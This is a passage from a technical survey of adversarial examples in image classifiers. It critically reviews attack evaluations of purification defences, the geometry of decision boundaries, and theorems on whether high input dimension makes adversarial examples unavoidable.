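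One of the classifiers, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, kept 100% robust accuracy under three iterative attacks with the cross-entropy loss, even at ε = 255/255. At that budget the attacker can turn a filled bubble into a blank one. The single-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to zero. A second ResNet-20, trained on a larger set that included borderline marks, seemed to grow more robust as the budget increased. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD was 16.8% at ε = 4/255 and 64.4% at ε = 255/255.

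The cause was rounding in the softmax probabilities. The task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident, and their gradients were often exactly zero. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, Auto-PGD reduced the second network's accuracy to zero at every budget they tried. It reduced the first network's accuracy to 50% at a budget of 64/255 and to zero at 255/255.

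FGSM's success on the first network is puzzling. FGSM uses only the gradient at the first step, which was zero for all 1,000 images in a separate check. It should have failed too, so its implementation probably differed in some way.

Biggio and colleagues encountered nearly vanishing gradients in ordinary neural networks in 2013, before Mahmood and colleagues reported what they believe is the first observation of masking in classifiers without a defence. Checks for masking are therefore necessary even when no one has tried to hide the gradient.

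The ballot study also shows that high robust accuracy may not be enough. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a 2-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. An attack that works on only 10% of the bubbles turns some blank ballots into votes for the loser and spoils some of the winner's. Under their assumptions, the candidate who should have lost then wins by 40.7% to about 40.2%. But many of the attacks failed once the bubbles were printed and scanned. At ε = 16/255, some classifiers still labelled every printed bubble correctly, although a linear one got every bubble wrong.

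### Diffusion-based purification

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The best-known ones use a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, for example, adds random noise to the input, runs the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. Removing the noise is meant to remove the perturbation too.

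Diffusion-based purification defences are hard to test because they combine randomness with a long chain of network evaluations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that most designers avoided differentiating through the chain and treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. DiffPure's designers did compute gradients for AutoAttack, but with a method whose accuracy depends on a numerical equation solver. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a later evaluation with PGD, EOT and full gradients reduced that figure to about 46.84%.

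BPDA with the identity function does badly against diffusion purifiers because the identity function is a poor substitute for them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers alter the structure of a clean image considerably, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave it almost unchanged. Researchers still turn to BPDA to save computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its purifiers with BPDA and EOT because full gradients require too much computation, and it leaves one purifier out of the adaptive test altogether, so its adaptive results should be treated as provisional.

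The thorough test in *ADBM* (2024) uses 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws each, which requires 4,000 gradients through the whole denoising chain for every image. Under this test, adding more denoising steps to DiffPure made little difference to its robustness and mostly increased the computation needed for the attack.

The randomness in diffusion-based purification also seems to matter more than its removal of the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports experiments with an attacker who knows the random draws in advance. It concludes that these defences work mainly by keeping the attacker from finding an effective direction, and that they have little ability to remove the perturbation.

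When a defence purifies images randomly, it matters how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an altered image is misclassified after 20% of its random purifications. A test with one purification will usually record the attack as a failure, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing once underestimates this risk. They also find that expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, can mislead the attack. For example, if brightening a pixel helps the attack in half of the draws and darkening it helps in the other half, the average gradient is close to zero, although either change would work half the time. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications.

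Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, go further and reject the idea that purification moves adversarial examples back towards natural images. They argue that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect targets the diffusion model, which then produces adversarial images itself. They blame the earlier results on inaccurate gradients and on tests with a single random purification. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence "collapses" once they account for randomness and repeated submissions. Talluri's survey (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, adds that taking a majority vote over several purifications doesn't prevent this.

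Some of the collapse comes from a change of threat model. Besides allowing repeated submissions, Kassis and colleagues developed an attack that makes low-frequency changes, limited by a measure of perceived similarity instead of an ℓp norm. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack leaves two standard diffusion purifiers with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That figure isn't comparable with the 46.84% for DiffPure, which measures robustness to norm-bounded changes. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that resists the same attack much better, but so far the evidence comes from its designers.

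### What a passed AutoAttack test establishes

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and say it isn't the ultimate attack. High accuracy under AutoAttack means that its four attacks, run with fixed settings, failed on most of the test images under one norm and one perturbation budget. The true robust accuracy may be lower, and how much lower depends on the kind of network.

For deterministic networks made of ordinary layers, the gap between measured and true robust accuracy can be small. One of the MNIST networks in the 2020 test was proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a form of adversarial training, accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% under a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. The second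 comparison is weaker evidence, because two gradient attacks can fail for the same reason.

AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness when a defence interferes with the gradient. It reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network to 18.50%, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for that defence reduced it to 0.16%, though the two groups may have tested different trained copies. DiffPure's accuracy was almost 24 points lower in the evaluation with full gradients than in its designers' AutoAttack evaluation. For a classifier with random, discontinuous or looping components, a good AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence of robustness until independent researchers have tested it with an attack designed for that particular defence.

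## The shape of the decision boundary near the data

Minimum-distance attacks search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, so they estimate how far an image lies from the decision boundary. Researchers have used these attacks to study the boundary's shape, and several explanations of adversarial examples depend on that shape.

### Stepping to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the boundary as flat, step to it, and repeat. For two classes with margin m, the update is

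x_{i+1} = x_i − m(x_i) ∇m(x_i) / ‖∇m(x_i)‖₂².

Each DeepFool step has length m/‖∇m‖₂, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, it multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. With more than two classes, each iteration steps to the nearest of the linearised boundaries.

On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM's sign step suits ℓ∞ budgets. FGSM also used a single ε, large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. The L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues is a better benchmark. On four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than that method's,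 and DeepFool ran many times faster.

DeepFool doesn't guarantee the shortest perturbation. Suppose the margin at distance t along the gradient direction is 1 − t − 2t², which reaches zero at t = 0.5. The slope at the start is −1, so DeepFool steps to t = 1, where the classifier's label is wrong, and stops with a perturbation twice as long as necessary.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, an attack designed to correct this. When FAB finds a point with a wrong label, it records the point, moves 10% of the way back to the original image, and linearises again. In the example, it would go back to t = 0.9, step to 0.57, and reach 0.50 one iteration later, if we ignore the slight overshoot that FAB adds to its steps. FAB also prevents the search from drifting by moving, at each iteration, to a weighted average of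 two points on the flat boundary: the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image.

Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five ℓ2 budgets, robust accuracy averaged 56.1% under DeepFool, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD outperformed FAB by 1.5 points. A practical advantage of FAB is that one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget, because it records a distance for each image.

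FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by c multiplies both m and ∇m by c, so c cancels in the update. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy, and 2.5% after Croce and Hein rescaled the logits and enlarged the steps. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without such tuning. FAB resists gradient masking, as Croce and Hein conclude, but only when the gradient's direction is still informative, as its failure on the k-winners-take-all network shows.

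### When curvature brings the boundary closer

The first-order distance is wrong if the margin bends on the way to the boundary. The second-order expansion is

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the margin and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. Let v be a unit vector at an angle θ to the direction of steepest descent. Moving a distance t along v gives

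m(x + tv) ≈ m(x) − t‖g‖₂ cos θ − ½kt², with k = −vᵀHv.

The number k measures how strongly the margin bends downwards along v. Putting the linear estimate t = m/‖g‖₂ into this formula shows that the boundary is closer than the estimate exactly when some direction satisfies

k > 2‖g‖₂²(1 − cos θ)/m.

In the direction of steepest descent, any downward bend is enough. At right angles to it, k has to exceed 2‖g‖₂²/m.

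For example, let m and ‖g‖₂ both equal 1, so that the linear estimate of the distance is 1. In the direction of steepest descent, the boundary is at distance 0.5 if k = 4, as in the DeepFool example, and at distance 2 if k = −0.5. In a direction at right angles to that one, the boundary is also at distance 0.5 if k = 8, although the gradient at x does not indicate that direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, prove a bound for the loss that carries over to the margin. If k is at most K in every direction, with K > 0, the distance to the boundary is at least

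(‖g‖₂/K)(√(1 + 2Km/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

With K = 8 in the example, that is 0.39. The bound is only as good as the second-order expansion.

For a ReLU network, the Hessian H is zero inside each linear region. The decision boundary consists of flat pieces, and *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines its curvature by the angles at which neighbouring pieces meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compare the loss gradients at two points a small but finite distance apart, which captures the bending over many regions.

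In one study, extra training on adversarial images greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. Before this training, a CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% robust accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Afterwards, it had 61.0% and 56.9%. The original network's loss therefore curves substantially even within this small perturbation budget, and a linear approximation fits the retrained network's loss better.

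Training networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial images tests whether low curvature causes robustness. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, the penalty raised one network's robust accuracy from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Flattening the loss can therefore provide much of the benefit of adversarial training. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also concludes that flatness seems to be a general property of more robust models.

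### Flat in most directions, connected throughout

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they found a nearby boundary point and computed the curvature there in every direction along the boundary. On both networks they tested, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

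The paper is inconsistent about which way the boundary bends. In its text, the average curvature near natural images is negative, but in its table the average is positive for 97% and 94% of them. The measurements therefore don't establish whether the boundary typically curves towards the image or away from it.

Different images share many of the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues computed 200 common directions from 100 training images, and the boundary was also strongly curved along them near images they hadn't used. Adversarial perturbations had 0.64 and 0.60 of their length within the space these directions span, compared with 0.25 for random noise. Fawzi and colleagues infer that the networks are vulnerable along these directions and insensitive to the rest. But the parts of a perturbation inside and outside the space add up by squared length, so a share of 0.64 is only 41% of the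 squared total, and most of a typical adversarial perturbation lies outside the space.

They also asked whether all inputs that a classifier gives the same label form a single connected region. Their algorithm draws a straight line between two inputs with the same label. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves its midpoint back inside and repeats the procedure on each half. On an ImageNet classifier, it found a path for every one of 1,000 pairs of natural images. It also found a path for every tested pair of a natural image and either an adversarial image or random noise altered to receive the same label.

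Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in decision regions. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface on which the label never changed. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops on six ImageNet classifiers. They checked the method on an artificial region with a known hole, and it correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole was large enough to detect.

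Both studies checked labels only at sampled points, and the paths and surfaces may pass through inputs with invalid pixel values. The results still count against the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered densely through the input space. They provide little information about how far images are from the decision boundary, because a connected region can still have thin extensions that pass close to images of every other class.

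### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that linearity and high dimension are not enough to cause vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. They also constructed image classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Moving an image across the boundary requires turning its right half grey, which a person would notice.

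One explanation for adversarial examples is that natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the input space, called the data manifold, and that the decision boundary can cross it at a shallow angle. Suppose inputs have two coordinates. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate puts every cat at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with the score "first coordinate plus ten times the second" also labels every input correctly, because the second term is never larger than 0.1 in magnitude. But its boundary is tilted by 84 degrees relative to the first classifier's, and a typical cat is only about 0.1 away from it. The shortest perturbation that reaches this boundary mostly changes the second coordinate, which hardly varies in the data.

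The perturbation can therefore be tiny and look like noise. Tanay and Griffin prove that, for linear classifiers, tilting the decision boundary can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without reducing accuracy. In their experiments, weaker regularisation (a smaller penalty on large weights) produced more tilting, because the classifier used low-variance directions to fit the last few training images. This may explain why training produces margins that are small relative to the weights, which the linearity explanation does not.

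The evidence for deep networks is indirect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the data manifold, and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The enlarged digits are a limited test of the effect of dimension, because interpolation adds pixels but little new information. A real high-resolution photograph has more low-variance directions in which a boundary could tilt.

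### Universal perturbations

In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and other researchers found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to most images. By definition, such a pattern can't be shorter than the shortest perturbation for any image it fools.

Shared curvature may explain why one small perturbation can fool a network on many images. If the boundary is a distance r from an image and curves towards it with curvature κ along a direction v, a step of about √(2r/κ) either way along v crosses the boundary. If many images share v, the same step can fool the network on all of them. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) cites a theoretical result that positively curved boundaries make a network more likely to be fooled by small universal perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues found shared directions that fit this explanation,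 but the curvature signs they report are contradictory, so they don't confirm that the boundary curves towards the image, as the explanation requires.

Universal perturbations don't require curvature, however. In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, a pattern that raises the "toaster" logit far enough above the others fools the classifier on every image that isn't of a toaster. We therefore can't infer from the existence of universal perturbations whether the boundary is flat or curved. Their existence shows that many images share vulnerable directions, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to the images.

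### Boundaries that cling to the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training has two phases. In the first, the boundary moves quickly from a random position to one very close to the data manifold. In the second, it slowly develops shallow dents that put it on the correct side of each training image.

In the model proposed by Shamir and colleagues, the data manifold is like a sheet of paper with cats and dogs marked on it, and the decision boundary is like a second sheet almost touching it, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs. Moving a cat image slightly off the paper can change its label, even if it is far from any dog on the paper. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and why they look like noise rather than the other class. Shamir and colleagues report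 that experiments on synthetic and natural datasets strongly support the model.

The model resembles an extreme form of tilting, in which the boundary runs nearly parallel to the data. If the model is right, one might expect the dents to curve the boundary along the directions in which images differ. Fawzi and colleagues found that differences between pairs of images had only 0.10 of their length in the subspace of directions in which the boundary curves near many images, a smaller share than random noise had. This is weak evidence against the model, because wide, shallow dents would curve the boundary only slightly, and the straight line between two images may not follow the manifold.

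### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

Tilted and clinging boundaries both imply that attacks push images off the data manifold, where training images give a network almost no information about how to label inputs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirms that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. This is weak support, because almost any small change to an image does the same. If the manifold had 20 dimensions within CIFAR-10's 3,072, a random perturbation would have, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold.

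The same paper also finds adversarial examples on the manifold by restricting the search to an approximation of it, so an attack can fool a classifier without leaving the manifold. Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, obtained such examples with a different approximation that doesn't use a neural network. They could describe the changes in terms people understand.

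The two kinds of example probably need different explanations. A misclassified input on the manifold is a realistic image, so the error is much like an ordinary test error. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* concludes that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation. It also finds that more training data improves a model's accuracy without reducing its ordinary robustness. The examples on the manifold show that networks are not reliable there, but they do not explain why off-manifold perturbations can be so small. Both findings depend on how well the approximation matches the true manifold, which nobody can observe directly.

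### The dimension of a network's perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli offer a more global explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all valid inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They hypothesize that this set has so many dimensions that it comes close to every image.

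To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise, raise the log-probability of the class by gradient steps, clip the pixels to the valid range, and stop once the probability passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways:

- The participation ratio is (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²), where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If the samples vary equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2.
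- The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than twice the first with probability 2^−d, which is one half on a line and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. With a limited number of samples, this method underestimates high dimensions.

Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class had a participation ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network with no robust accuracy, the perceptual manifold's ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension were about 20 for the images and at least 500 for the manifold.

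Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class. The most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, still far above that of the natural images. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as dogs, deer or horses. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and nearly zero for the highest-dimensional ones. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

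These correlations support a causal claim less than they seem to, because the sampling method makes the measured dimension depend on the distance. If the network is easy to fool, a noise image needs only a tiny change to reach 90%, so the samples remain almost identical to the starting noise. The participation ratios reported for ordinary networks, about 3,060 for CIFAR-10 and over 130,000 for ImageNet, are close to the estimates one would get from a million uniformly random images of the same sizes, about 3,063 and 131,000. If the sampling had started from natural images, the samples would have stayed close to those images, and the ratio for the same network would probably have been near 10.

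The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, which is not a dimension in the strict sense. A network's probabilities vary continuously, so if it assigns a class more than 90% probability at one input, it also does so at all sufficiently close valid inputs. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust.

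Salvatore and colleagues base their causal argument on a toy model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains a term (D − d)/6, so it shrinks as d grows. They report that it falls from about 500 to about 50. But an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has a squared ℓ2 length of at most 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is too far for a standard attack to reach.

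Confidence is another confounder. Robust networks typically give 60% to 70% probability to the correct class of a test image, while ordinary ones often give at least 95%. A robust network therefore needs unusually strong evidence to reach the 90% threshold, which lengthens the path from the noise. Dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1 would also shrink the perceptual manifold, and could empty it, without changing any label or the distance to any decision boundary.

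The study shows that confident class regions lie further from random noise in more robust networks. The distances were similar when the starting points were natural images, so the result isn't specific to noise. To show that high dimension causes vulnerability, researchers would need to lower the dimension by some means other than robustness training, hold confidence fixed, and find that robust accuracy rises.

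## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Better training might fix a decision boundary that tilts towards the data or lies very close to it. Researchers have also studied whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples when its inputs have thousands of dimensions. Their work relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional probability distributions. In such a distribution, any set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost every point. If a classifier's errors form such a set, almost every input has an error nearby, regardless of how the classifier works.

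### The Gaussian case

In a standard Gaussian distribution, the d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Let μ be the probability that the classifier errs on a random input, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a single normal variable. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in this form, for μ below one half:

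median ℓ2 distance from a random input to the nearest error ≤ −Φ^(−1)(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has length √3,072, or about 55, so 2.33 is about 4% of its length. More generally, the share of inputs within ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ^(−1)(μ) + ε), so for the same error rate, at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error.

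The bound is exact when the errors fill a half-space. Suppose the classifier errs whenever the first coordinate, x_1, exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. A correctly classified input is 2.33 − x_1 away from the nearest error. The median of x_1 is zero, so the median distance is 2.33. No other set of errors with the same 1% rate gives a larger median distance. If the classifier errs when x_1 is above 2.58 or below −2.58, the error rate is still 1%, but the median distance is only 1.90. If it errs on the 1% of inputs farthest from the origin, the median distance is about 1.64.

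The number of dimensions, d, doesn't appear in the bound, but it matters because typical inputs get longer as d grows, while their spread along any single direction stays the same. In three dimensions the typical length is about 1.7, so an error 2.33 away is not close. The bound grows slowly as accuracy improves, from 2.33 at an error rate of 1% to 4.75 at one in a million.

### Errors in random noise

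Ford and colleagues applied the inequality to copies of a single photograph with Gaussian noise added. Unlike photographs in general, these copies follow a standard Gaussian, apart from a shift and a change of scale. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 per pixel value and a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an image it misclassifies, while a typical copy is 5.54 away from the original.

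This guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the clean image they were made from. For a linear classifier, the clean image is also exactly 0.23 from an error. To test whether neural networks behave similarly, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean image. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most distances were close to the linear prediction. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network departed from the pattern more clearly, since it was more resistant to small perturbations but no more resistant to noise.

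With these results, the question becomes why networks misclassify noisy inputs. Such errors are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 per pixel value classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a made-up dataset with two classes, one spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that for any model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most of order Φ^(−1)(1 − μ)/√d. The average distance is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere that a plane cuts off. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate,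 the formula gives a distance of about 0.10.

They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but PGD restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

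Even the best possible boundary, a sphere of radius 1.15, is only 0.15 from each class, so the distance of 0.18 is not very striking. It is more surprising that a network that seemed perfect makes errors on the data itself.

Errors are avoidable on this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared hidden units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned to classify both spheres without error. With a million examples, most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, although the network's estimated error rate was 10^−11 or lower. When they started training from an error-free solution, the average loss kept falling, but errors reappeared within 1,000 steps. Such rare errors add little to the average loss, so training on it does little to remove them.

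*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the spheres by comparing distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly √2 (about 1.41) apart. A point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from points on the inner sphere and 1.84 from other points on the outer sphere. The classifier therefore assigns an input to the inner sphere if many training points lie within slightly more than 1.41 of it. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes each distance by at most 0.1, which is too little to bring an outer point's distances below that threshold.

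Gilmer and colleagues tested how far the theorem might extend to real images. On MNIST, they constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, a gap that no theorem using the error rate alone can explain.

Unlike points on the sphere, MNIST digits vary far more in some directions than in others. The distant half-space cuts across a direction of high variance. Another half-space, across a direction of low variance, contains only 0.01% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 0.084. This fits the boundary-tilting account, in which the direction of the boundary matters more than the number of errors.

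### Theorems for broader classes of data

Some theorems showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable assume that the classifier already makes mistakes, while others cover classifiers with no test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) emphasises this distinction, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main results of both kinds.

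Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody generalised the argument for classifiers that make mistakes. Their theorem uses the concentration function α(ε), the largest possible probability that an input lies further than ε from a set that has probability at least one half. If α falls quickly enough as the dimension grows, any classifier with a fixed error rate has errors close to most inputs, relative to the inputs' size. The theorem covers the uniform distribution on the unit cube and Lévy families, which include high-dimensional spheres.

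Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for errors. They consider inputs in the cube [0, 1]^d and any classifier that gives a particular label to less than half of the cube's volume. Let U be the highest probability density that the class with this label reaches anywhere. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who correct a misprint in the original theorem, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of a differently labelled input, with probability at least

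1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

If a class is spread evenly over the cube, U = 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is 99.3%. For comparison, two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 23 apart.

The theorem holds for any labelling of the cube, including a careful person's. If photographs met its conditions with a small U, people would also mistake almost every cat for something else after a change of length 1, or about 4.6 steps per colour value. They don't, so photographs can't be spread through the cube as those conditions require.

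Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi (2018) assumed instead that a smooth function generates the images from a Gaussian vector, and showed that any classifier then has adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier gives each of ten labels to a tenth of the generated images. By the Gaussian inequality, a change of length 1 in the vector can change the label of at least 88% of them. That is about a tenth of the typical length of a 100-dimensional vector. If the function stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the image moves by at most L.

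The result weakens as L grows. The smoothness assumption also matters because a continuous generator can morph any cat gradually into any dog, so some generated images must lie right at the boundary between labels. Real classes, though, might have an empty gap between them.

### Separated and concentrated classes

In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found that they are larger than the usual perturbation budgets. If every two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap, and some classifier labels all of these balls correctly. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest stored image, does this for the images it stores. The measurements show that robustness is possible on the images in the dataset, but they don't guarantee it on new images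 or show that a network can learn it.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) gave conditions on the whole distribution for a robust classifier to exist. In the summary by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, a class is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−ad) for some a > 0, where d is the dimension. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, and one does exist if the classes are also well separated.

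An exponentially small volume is a mild condition in high dimensions. If each of 3,072 colour values stays within half of its range, the volume is 2^−3,072, which corresponds to a = 0.69, and the density U is at least 2^3,072. In this case, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives a useful guarantee only if the attacker can change each value by about 0.47 of its range, which is enough to turn almost any image grey.

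### Varying the input dimension

Comparing datasets such as MNIST and ImageNet can't isolate the effect of dimension, because their images differ in content as well as size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore reduced the same images to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. They used three datasets: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (AI-generated images, which the classifier must match to one of ten generators). For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs, once without a defence and once with each of three defences (adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising), which gave 192 networks.

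They first tested whether the classes are localised, using image sizes from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96. For each class, they took the smallest box aligned with the data's principal axes that contained all the images, and computed λ = −log(volume)/d. Averaged over classes, λ was between 0.80 and 1.28 at 32 × 32 and between 2.27 and 2.91 at 96 × 96. Classes therefore occupy exponentially small volumes, which makes the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous at realistic perturbation sizes.

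The evidence that λ rises is weaker than the evidence that it is large. Images at 96 × 96 have 27,648 dimensions, and each class had about 30,000 images or slightly more, most of them altered copies of a few hundred originals. With so few samples, the data will seem to have almost no variance along some principal axes, whatever the true distribution. I estimate that sampling error alone would add roughly 0.4 to λ if the samples were independent and evenly spread.

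 This is too small to explain the whole rise.

The attacks were then used to find the smallest distortion that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table compares the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. Distortion is the mean squared change per colour value, and the last column gives the equivalent total ℓ2 length.

| Dataset | Distortion at 64 × 64 | Distortion at 400 × 400 | Reduction | Total ℓ2 length |
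|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 15 times | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 6 times | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 23 times | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Larger images needed smaller changes per value, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension grows. But the number of values grew by a factor of 39, so the ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose in all three cases. If that length had stayed fixed, as in the Gaussian bound, the distortion would have fallen by a factor of 39.

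The greater sensitivity per value is avoidable. A classifier could average each 4 × 4 block of a 256 × 256 image and pass the result to a network for 64 × 64 images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would withstand at least as much distortion per value as the 64 × 64 network does, which is more than the networks trained on larger images withstood.

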